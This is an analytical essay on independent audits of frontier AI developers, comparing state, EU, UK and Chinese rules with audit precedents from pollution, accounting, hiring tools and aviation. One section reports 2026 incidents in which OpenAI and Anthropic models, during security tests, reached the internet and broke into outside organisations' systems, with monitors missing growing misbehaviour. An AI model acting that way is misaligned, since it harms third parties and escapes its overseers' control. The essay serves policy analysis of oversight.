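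New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires a recurring audit, and Latham & Watkins found no equivalent of the Illinois audit in either state. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois requirement as a move from companies' own disclosures to independent verification.

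Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together create a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. The argument is convincing for the frameworks and incident reports, on which the states largely agree. For audits, the national standard would be a single state's law. That law could still have effects elsewhere, because it requires developers to publish the auditor's report on their websites, where customers in other states can read it.

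California's privacy regulations also require security audits, and they cover far more companies. A business must have a yearly cybersecurity audit if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The requirement also covers businesses with revenue above about $26.6 million that handle the personal information of at least 250,000 Californians or the sensitive information of at least 50,000. The largest businesses must complete their first audit report by 1 April 2028, those with revenue of $50 million to $100 million by April 2029, and smaller ones by April 2030.

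This rule could apply to the online shop. If the shop had revenue of $30 million and records on 300,000 Californians, it would need its first audit report by April 2030. The auditor would examine things like passwords, encryption and who can open the customer database. Since the refund agent can open it, she should ask about the agent's permissions. But the rules protect personal information and do not single out language models, so she would not have to test how the agent responds to hostile emails.

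The regulation requires a security audit, but the auditor can be one of the shop's own employees, as long as she is qualified, can judge independently and does not report to the people who run the security programme.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The Illinois audit could disappear before it starts if Congress overrides state AI laws. The Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them in July 2025. In December that year, the President signed an executive order against varying state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime." An executive order cannot repeal a state's statute, so without Congress the administration can only challenge the statute in court or put pressure on the state through federal funding.

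The White House has asked Congress to override state laws in favour of federal standards, without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). This was still a proposal in July. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said technological change had made the House's earlier plans for AI legislation obsolete. The state laws remain in place.

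Developers can reasonably complain that each extra state could add its own deadlines, forms and definitions. That complaint is weaker against these three laws than against state AI laws in general, because the drafters of these three copied so much from one another.

The Illinois law also lets a developer comply with federal rules instead of the state's if the emergency management agency designates those rules as equivalent. To qualify, they must include comparable incident reporting and independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The White House accord would meet neither requirement, because its four layers include no duty to report incidents to the government and it sets no rules on auditors' competence or financial interests. If Congress overrode the Illinois law, however, this clause would not preserve the audit requirement.

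### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk uses of AI and another for general-purpose models. Neither requires a yearly outside audit of a developer.

High-risk systems include those that companies use to screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, and some that are part of regulated products. The companies that put these systems on the market, called providers, must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical records, protect the system against attack and report serious incidents. Before selling the system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that it meets these requirements.

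For most of the listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself. A company selling software that ranks job applicants checks its own quality system and technical documents, signs a declaration and puts the EU's CE mark on the product. No outsider has examined anything in this case, though many buyers take the mark as a sign of outside approval.

Outside assessment applies in two situations. A provider of certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, must use an independent assessor, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied official technical standards. AI in a regulated product follows that product's assessment procedure, so if diagnostic software already needs a notified body's approval as a medical device, the notified body examines its AI as part of that process. The assessor examines the particular system and the provider's quality management,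 but does not audit the company that trained the underlying model.

Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The shop's refund agent is on neither list. If the shop sells to customers in Poland, it has to make sure they know they are dealing with an AI system, but it does not need a conformity assessment.

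The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate capable models below that level. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the European rules but not the Illinois definition.

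Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by testing them with simulated attacks. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It may fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, about a hundred times the highest penalty in Illinois.

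A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply, and it contains stronger commitments on outside checks than the Act does. Developers who sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their most capable models. They may skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if they search for suitable evaluators and cannot find any. The second exception is understandable while experts are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help increase their number.

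Signatories agree to protect unreleased weights against insiders and against outside attackers other than states. This is close to level 3 on RAND's scale. The code lists independent security reviews, where needed, as one way to confirm that the protections work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission how it does so.

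The code's evaluators measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. They do not have to examine whether executives ignored a warning, or whether the company followed its own framework, which the Illinois auditor would. European regulators can investigate such questions themselves and impose much larger fines, but no one is required to do so every year. The EU left yearly independent audits out of the AI Act, although another EU law already required them for very large online platforms.

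### The United Kingdom and China

The UK has no general AI statute and does not require developers to have their models audited. AISI tests frontier models only if the developer agrees, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Under data protection law, an organisation must assess the risks before using personal data in ways likely to endanger people's rights, and must report serious data breaches within 72 hours. The data protection regulator can also compel an organisation to accept an inspection, which could cover an AI system that handles personal data, but it chooses whom to inspect and never inspects most organisations.

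China relies more on government approval before launch. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, whose local offices test the service. A company can do the assessment itself or hire someone to do it. "Security" here includes political content, so a service may pass because it avoids forbidden subjects and still be open to prompt injection. Separate privacy rules require any company that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people to audit its compliance at least every two years. The company may use its own staff, but after a serious leak the regulator can order it to hire an outside auditor.

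## What companies do when monitoring is left to them

Where no law requires an outside audit, the company decides what to examine and how thoroughly, who does the work, what to publish and whether to act on the result. Each decision can be reasonable by itself and still help to hide a problem. The AI firm behind the online shop's refund agent might test the model it sells but not the one its own staff use. It might replay a fixed set of attacks because that is cheap, give the job to the team that built the safeguards because they know the system, and publish only a summary because the details would help attackers. The shop would then read, without anyone having lied, that the model had passed its safety tests.

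### Why a company may decline an audit worth having

Suppose an AI company can buy a yearly audit for $2 million, and the audit would cut the chance of a serious incident from 2% a year to 1%. An incident would cost the company $100 million and other people $900 million.

| | Loss in an incident | Average yearly saving from the audit | Result after paying $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | $100 million | $1 million | Loses $1 million |
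| Everyone, including the company | $1 billion | $10 million | Gains $8 million |

The company declines the audit, which is the right decision by its own accounts but leaves society $8 million a year worse off on average. Economists call the $900 million an externality, meaning a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. The audit would pay for itself only if the company bore at least $200 million of the loss, a fifth of the total rather than the tenth it bears now.

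Without the audit, there is a 98% chance that nothing happens this year and an 82% chance that nothing happens for ten years. An executive who cancels it is therefore unlikely to learn soon from experience that this was a mistake, and will probably look prudent for a whole career at the company.

Customers could in principle pay for the audit themselves. If 1,000 business customers would bear $500 million of the outside loss, the audit saves them an average of $5,000 a year each and costs $2,000 each. But they can't easily tell a thorough audit from a weak one. A rival can buy a cheap examination, put a badge on its website and charge less, and the careful company then has to accept lower profits or stop being careful. Competition also discourages audits that delay a launch. If a rival signs up the customers during a month's delay, the delay may cost far more than the auditor's fee.

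### Pressure from customers, insurers and courts

Customers and insurers can change this calculation, and some evidence suggests that they do. In DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official British survey of 2,112 businesses, the share of large businesses that required suppliers to meet some security standard rose from 21% to 41% in one year. Over the same year, the share holding Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security controls, rose from 21% to 35% among large businesses and from 5% to 12% among small ones.

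The interviews suggest that customers contributed to the increase, although the survey doesn't prove that they caused it. A small technology business was looking into the certificate "purely because clients are asking for it", and a charity said insurance would be unaffordable without it. A large property company now requires new suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials Plus, the stricter version, because it includes a technical check by outsiders.

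Most businesses demand less of their suppliers. Across all sizes, 11% required suppliers to hold any certificate, and 15% reviewed the risks from immediate suppliers. One medium-sized business bought a customer database after pointing out that it didn't support a second login check. Customers also tend to ask for existing certificates such as Cyber Essentials, which covers things like firewalls and software updates but not prompt injection.

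If an insurer's policy covers only the company's $100 million loss, the audit is worth only $1 million a year to the insurer too. Legal liability can give the company a stronger reason to audit, because it shifts some of the outside loss back to the company. In the example, an extra $100 million in expected damages per incident would make the audit break even. Courts sometimes award such sums. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. But victims must discover who harmed them and then prove it, which is difficult when the company holds the records.

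Reputation seems to be a weak incentive for ordinary businesses. Among British businesses that had identified a breach or attack, 3% reported damage to their reputation and 5% reported a loss of revenue or share value. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0. Many of these incidents were phishing emails, and some attacks never got past the company's defences, so the figures are weak evidence of the harm a serious breach would cause. But they help explain why a typical manager feels no urgency.

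A shareholder bears part of the company's $100 million loss but none of the other $900 million, so she has as little financial reason as the managers to want the audit. An investor who also owns shares in the companies that would be harmed has more reason to ask for it.

### What ordinary organisations report

Surveys differ widely on how many organisations check the security of their AI. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), written with the consulting firm Accenture, 64% had a process for doing so. The results are much less encouraging in the yearly study of data breaches that IBM (2026) sponsored and published, and in the official British survey.

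| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 804 executives, academics and officials in 92 countries | 64% had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them | Up from 37% |
| IBM | 602 organisations that had suffered a breach | 32% had a policy for governing AI in place | Down from 37% |
| DSIT and Home Office | 2,112 British businesses, more than half of them very small | 24% of those using, adopting or considering AI had security practices for it | New question |

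Much of the gap comes from who answered each survey. According to AB magazine, the Forum's respondents included senior executives and public-sector cybersecurity leaders. Their organisations probably take security more seriously than most. The British sample includes many tiny businesses with no security staff.

The Forum asked whether the organisation had "a process in place", and a manager could truthfully answer yes even if that process was a one-page questionnaire. Only 40% said they reviewed their tools periodically, while 24% said they reviewed them once. A single check is of limited use for a system like the refund agent, because the supplier may replace the underlying model a month later.

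The British figure of 24% understates the share of AI-using businesses that have security practices for AI, because it also covers businesses that were only considering AI. About 21% of all businesses had adopted AI, while 31% were in the wider group that had adopted it, were adopting it or were considering it. At most about 35% of AI users had such practices, assuming every business with them already used AI. Of the wider group, another 38% planned to introduce such practices within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

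IBM's study has the most detail, and ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports much of that detail. Of six AI governance measures that the study covered in both years, five became less common. The share of organisations with a strict approval process for new AI fell from 45% to 38%, and the share that regularly looked for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%. Only adversarial testing became more common, rising from 22% to 25%. Meanwhile, the share of organisations reporting a security incident that involved an AI model or application rose from 13% to 21%.

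These changes may partly reflect the sample. The Ponemon Institute, which did the research, studied different organisations each year and chose them by judgement, not at random. All of them had suffered a breach, so the study can't show how they differ from organisations that avoided one.

The study's most quoted finding is that 92% of organisations with an AI-related incident lacked proper access controls on their AI. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, reports that in about one in five affected companies the attacker entered through a connected program or a badly configured cloud service. Across all the breached organisations in the study, about 60% did not report access controls on their AI models and data. The higher rate among those with an AI-related incident suggests that access controls help, although organisations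 that have them may also be more careful in other ways. IBM also sells access controls, which is a further reason not to rely on this finding alone.

Organisations can't check AI they don't know about, and the evidence on how many keep an inventory of their AI is weak. The closest measure is the 29% in IBM's study that regularly looked for unapproved AI. In Britain, 29% of all businesses and 70% of large ones had a list of critical assets of any kind. Together, the surveys suggest that most large, security-conscious organisations do some kind of check before using AI, and that most other businesses using AI have no security practices specific to it.

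### How well developers kept earlier promises

Frontier developers have a mixed record of keeping earlier promises, even though they have more expertise than these organisations and receive far more public attention. Both advantages ought to make voluntary monitoring work better for them.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as red teaming and protecting model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from the companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

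The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the lower figure fits its company-by-company results.) A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The companies hadn't promised to publish evidence on this point, details can help thieves, and some of the signatories hardly develop models. Still, for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company gave public evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed something without endangering their security.

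High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because several made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also can't tell whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same anyway. They think the main flaw was the design of the commitments, which were vague and included no way to check them. The White House accord of 2026 improves on this by setting deadlines and promising outside assessments.

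At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Eight had not done so as of late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in a young field. Their more serious criticism was that many commitments were too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept them.

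### The AI Safety Index

The most recent broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, which covers nine companies. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and harm already done. They also sent each company a questionnaire, which five answered. xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition. Seven experts then graded the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

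Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 on a scale where an A is 4.0. Meta scored 1.32, and the other five companies scored below 1. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which companies disclose more and have more developed procedures, but small differences mean little because another panel could weight the same evidence differently.

A larger limitation is that the index depends mainly on what companies choose to reveal. The institute says it can't verify their claims independently, and it did not assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this. A company could therefore score well on persuasive documents despite poor practice, and would score badly if it kept its good work secret.

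Even so, the reviewers found gaps at the leading companies. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and developers had paid some of the outside testers they used. No company had run controlled experiments on whether its flagship model helps people cause serious harm. The economic example predicts that companies will neglect such checks, because they cost money, may delay a release and mostly protect other people.

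### Anthropic's promise to pause

Keeping a promise to stop developing a dangerous model can cost a company more than most other safety commitments. The Seoul signatories, including Anthropic, agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic's own policy also committed it to pause whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own commitment, and under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy it will consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors are doing.

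There is a serious argument for the change. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the others will still build dangerous models, and they may take fewer precautions. The developer that stopped would also lose the money and influence it could have used to make AI safer.

Every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause commitments too. One of its reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The leading developers now say they could support a pause if several companies in several countries stopped at once on terms that everyone could verify. Verification would require outside inspectors with much more access than any have today, since no developer would trust a rival's claim to have stopped.

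Anthropic made the change openly, so critics could object to it. But an auditor who checked the company in March 2026 against the policy it had in place at the time would have found no violation, because a company that writes its own rules can stay in compliance by changing them.

### Models that reached outside systems during tests

The best evidence on self-monitoring comes from July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had got into other organisations' systems during security tests. In OpenAI's case, the models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes enough dates to show who noticed what.

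| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| 11 July | Agents begin running commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
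| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

Hugging Face found and stopped the attack on its systems, and told the public three days before the alert at OpenAI. OpenAI took about seven weeks to go from the first warning to an investigation that uncovered the problem. It had the information it needed to prevent the break-in, but the warning never reached the managers who handled the July outage, so they restarted the tests without understanding what had been going on.

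OpenAI had also chosen to run the tests without the safeguards it uses on released products, so that it could measure the models' hacking ability. That was sensible, but it left the most dangerous activity with less protection than ordinary customers' conversations. After the incident, the company searched its records again with improved monitors and found that similar misbehaviour, which nobody had looked for thoroughly enough at the time, had been increasing during training.

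Most of the harm also fell on another company, Hugging Face, which lost some private data and had to rebuild its defences in response to an attack it had done nothing to provoke. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its customers' data. It still suffered a considerable setback because it delayed training and accepted slower research, but the setback would have been smaller if Hugging Face had never found out about the attack.

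OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing. It admitted responsibility one day after making the connection, and it asked the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what had happened. But Hugging Face was already investigating a public incident, so silence would have been risky. The case can't show whether OpenAI would have disclosed a break-in that the victim hadn't noticed.

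Public pressure seems to have helped bring out the details. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, asking for far more information so that others could learn from the incident. At the end of July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI (2026) had promised a technical report in that post. The late-May warning did not appear in the post or its July updates, and became public with the August report. Reputation worked as an incentive here, but only after the victim had publicly disclosed the incident.

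Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence for self-monitoring, because the company found the problem in its own records and decided to publish it. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, it announced that three versions of Claude had gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's models gained unauthorized 'real-world' access during testing*. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's incident prompted the search, or at least the announcement. Anthropic did not name the organisations, which makes its account harder for outsiders to check.

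An outside auditor would probably not have found these cases by sampling. If each organisation was affected in one run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the three. Anthropic could search everything because it had all the records, staff who understood them, and the computing power. An auditor could still have asked in advance whether anyone had confirmed that the test environments were cut off from the internet, and a proper answer might have prevented all three cases.

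Testing by an independent body doesn't guarantee containment either. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked "real people and organizations" in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute has no model to sell, so commercial pressure can't explain its failure to contain them. More likely, testers of all kinds had underestimated how much isolation the newest models need.

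The incidents also show how little outsiders can learn from public documents. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. By then, a team inside OpenAI had seen the first unauthorised internet access.

### Employees who report problems

When a company monitors itself, it depends on employees who will report bad news and managers who will listen. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was one of only two companies in its index with a published whistleblowing policy, but the institute's reviewers thought OpenAI's record did not match the policy.

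The question became more pressing on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

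The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reports being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and says that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

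## Whether requiring audits works, and the case for and against it

A law can require a company to have an audit, but the company may still pay for one that finds nothing. No frontier developer has yet had to undergo an outside audit, so the best evidence comes from compulsory checks on factory pollution, company accounts, hiring software and aircraft.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent the readings to the state regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. They had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for a false report.

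*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different audit system on 473 factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half the factories to the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest in the old one.

| | Ordinary system | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
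| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | A common pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who rechecked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineers from independent colleges, who remeasured 20% of them without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Auditing a typical textile factory properly cost about 40,000 rupees, more than the ordinary price of an audit, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

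The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of factories in the ordinary system to check the auditors' readings. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had put 73% of their particle readings just below the limit, while only 19% of the engineers' readings fell there. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

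The trial cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly in the trial factories, so the improvement can't be due entirely to better auditors joining the trial.

Average pollution from factories in the trial also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary), but the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because they were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

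The trial has some limits. About 30% of factories in both groups filed no audit report, though some had closed or were ineligible. A few extremely dirty factories account for part of the fall in pollution, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11. They also tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

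Gujarat's regulator approved the main changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. Such a reform is therefore politically possible, at least where companies are small and the regulator already has power over them.

Audits of AI systems are harder to recheck. The engineers could measure the same chimney about ten days after the auditor, with the same kind of instrument. A second team checking an AI audit would need a saved copy of the same model, connected to the same tools. There is also no agreed unit for measuring resistance to prompt injection.

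Frontier AI also has too few companies for occasional rechecks to deter auditors. If a pollution auditor falsified five readings and each had a 20% chance of being rechecked, there would be a 67% chance that engineers remeasured at least one. An AI auditor who writes one opinion a year would face only a 20% chance of a recheck. But with so few developers, an overseer could recheck every audit.

Random assignment of auditors would also need to change, because an auditor may take months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is costly.

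### Internal-control audits after Enron

After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under section 404, managers must assess the controls that keep their company's accounts accurate, and the outside auditors of larger listed companies must give their own opinion on those controls. An audit of these controls is more like an audit of an AI developer than a pollution reading is, because the auditor examines how the company works.

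Companies still choose and pay these auditors. The main safeguard is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

Researchers have studied the effects by comparing companies on either side of an exemption for those with less than $75 million of publicly held shares. In a 2010 paper, the economist Peter Iliev found that the requirement roughly doubled audit fees for small companies near the threshold. Their managers reported profits more cautiously, which suggests that the audits changed behaviour. But the companies' market value fell, so the costs to shareholders in small companies seem to have exceeded the benefits.

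The accounting researchers Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay reached a less negative conclusion in 2017. They estimated that exempt companies saved about $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that some left weak controls undisclosed and unrepaired, at a cost of about $719 million in lower earnings. The earnings estimate is uncertain because the researchers had to infer which companies had undisclosed weaknesses. The two findings are compatible because Iliev studied the first years of the requirement, before the overseer replaced its original auditing standard with a less burdensome one in 2007.

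The early costs are a reasonable guide to what AI audits could cost at first, since AI auditors would also start without much practice. It is less clear that AI audits would bring the same benefits. Accountants had settled rules for what correct accounts look like. False accounts also often come to light when the money runs out, while a developer's weak security may stay hidden until someone steals a model.

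### New York City's hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish the results. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. For example, if it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, women have an impact ratio of 0.6. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

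*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because some may not have used such tools. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools qualify.

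An employer with a bad audit result also has a reason not to publish it. Lawyers may advise a client that ignoring the law is less risky than publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination suit, according to researchers quoted in Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The published audits may therefore make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

Enforcement did little to change this calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had found one problem among 32 companies, where the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when an employer disclosed nothing, and it did little checking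 unprompted. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her is unlikely to complain. The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

AI laws with computing thresholds have a similar weakness, because developers calculate for themselves whether they are covered.

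### Boeing's 737 MAX

US aviation law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of its aircraft certification work to the manufacturer's own employees. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. In 2020, a US House committee investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the system from the FAA, and that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had not passed on safety concerns.

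Delegation makes sense because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than officials did, and governments will be tempted to delegate with AI for the same reason. The case is a warning about relying on a company's own staff, but it doesn't show that delegated certification always fails, because the FAA had used it for decades while flying became much safer. Congress kept the system and gave the FAA more control over who may act on the agency's behalf.

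### Why some audits changed behaviour

| Case | Who chose and paid the examiner | Rechecks | Criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The factory | Almost none | Numerical limits | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
| Gujarat, trial | Researchers chose, and a common pool paid | 20% of readings | The same limits | About 80% fewer false readings, and less pollution from the worst factories |
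| US internal controls | The company | An overseer inspects auditors' work | Detailed standards | More cautious accounts, and high early costs for small companies |
| New York City | The employer | Little checking by the city | A formula without a pass mark | Few published audits |
| 737 MAX | Boeing employed them | The FAA reviewed part of the work | Detailed technical rules | Examiners approved a dangerous design |

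Clear criteria alone were not enough. Both groups of factories in Gujarat faced the same limits, regulator and penalties, but their auditors reported very differently. The difference came from who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether anyone rechecked the work. This comparison gives the best evidence of cause in the table because factories were randomly assigned to the new system.

Once the regulator had accurate readings, penalties gave the dirtiest factories a reason to clean up. In New York, an employer risks a small fine for publishing nothing and an expensive lawsuit for publishing a bad result, so employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. A law on AI audits should therefore make refusing an audit more costly than receiving a critical one.

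The American accounting rules show that audits can be worthwhile even when companies pay their own auditors, if somebody with real power inspects those auditors. But auditors of frontier AI would depend on far fewer clients than auditors of company accounts do, so there is a stronger case for not letting developers choose their own auditors.

### Objections to a mandate, and the replies

Auditors of frontier AI have no settled standards, so a law requiring audit opinions now may produce opinions that mean little. Legislators could also make poor methods compulsory. A law specifying fixed suites of prompt injection attacks, for example, would oblige companies to pay for tests that adaptive attackers have already made unreliable. The best reply is that standards can develop after a requirement begins, as they did for internal controls, where the overseer revised its standard after three years.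 Legislators can state what an audit must establish and leave the methods to a body that can update them. Customers would still struggle to compare opinions from the first few years.

The shortage of auditors is a more immediate problem. METR needed about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to examine one question at Anthropic. If a full audit took 15 people one year, auditing six developers would take 90 specialists, many of whom now work for the developers. A law with a delayed start could probably attract that many. But if it also covered 10,000 companies that use AI, and each needed one auditor for a month, those audits would occupy more than 800 people all year. A government that wants useful audits should therefore begin with the few companies whose failures could do the most harm.

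The cost of an audit doesn't shrink in proportion to a company's revenue. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of revenue at a company with $500 million a year, but 20% at a start-up with $10 million. Legislators can exempt small companies, as Congress did with internal controls and Illinois has done with its revenue threshold. But the study by Ge and colleagues shows that exemptions can have hidden costs, and a small company could conceivably train a dangerous model. A cheaper requirement, such as a government test of any model that shows dangerous abilities, could cover that case without a full audit.

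Every auditor is another person a thief could bribe or hack, and the attacks on METR's systems show that this danger is real. But auditors can work on the developer's equipment, and a law could restrict what they take away. If 1,000 employees already have access to sensitive systems, ten auditors add 1% to the number of people a thief could target, and they may find weaknesses that pose a far greater risk.

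Some critics expect companies to treat audits as paperwork, and the experience of Gujarat's ordinary system supports this view. The regulator there at least knew that the reports were unreliable and mostly ignored them. But the online shop might believe a worthless audit of the AI firm behind its refund agent and decide that it no longer needed a daily cap on refunds. The shop could then be worse off than with no audit. Rechecks are the best defence because they show how often auditors are wrong. Requiring auditors to publish what they did not examine also helps. The shop could still be falsely reassured, but without audits it would be relying on the developer's own assurances, which can be just as misleading.

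Audits could also slow progress, delaying useful medicines as well as dangerous models, and companies in countries without audits might catch up. The delay depends on when the audit takes place. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois takes up staff time but doesn't hold up a release. A rule that no model may launch before an examiner approves it could cause long delays. Supporters of such a rule need to show that the harm it prevents justifies the delay. That is plausible for a model that can break into well-defended networks, but much less so for a slightly better chatbot.

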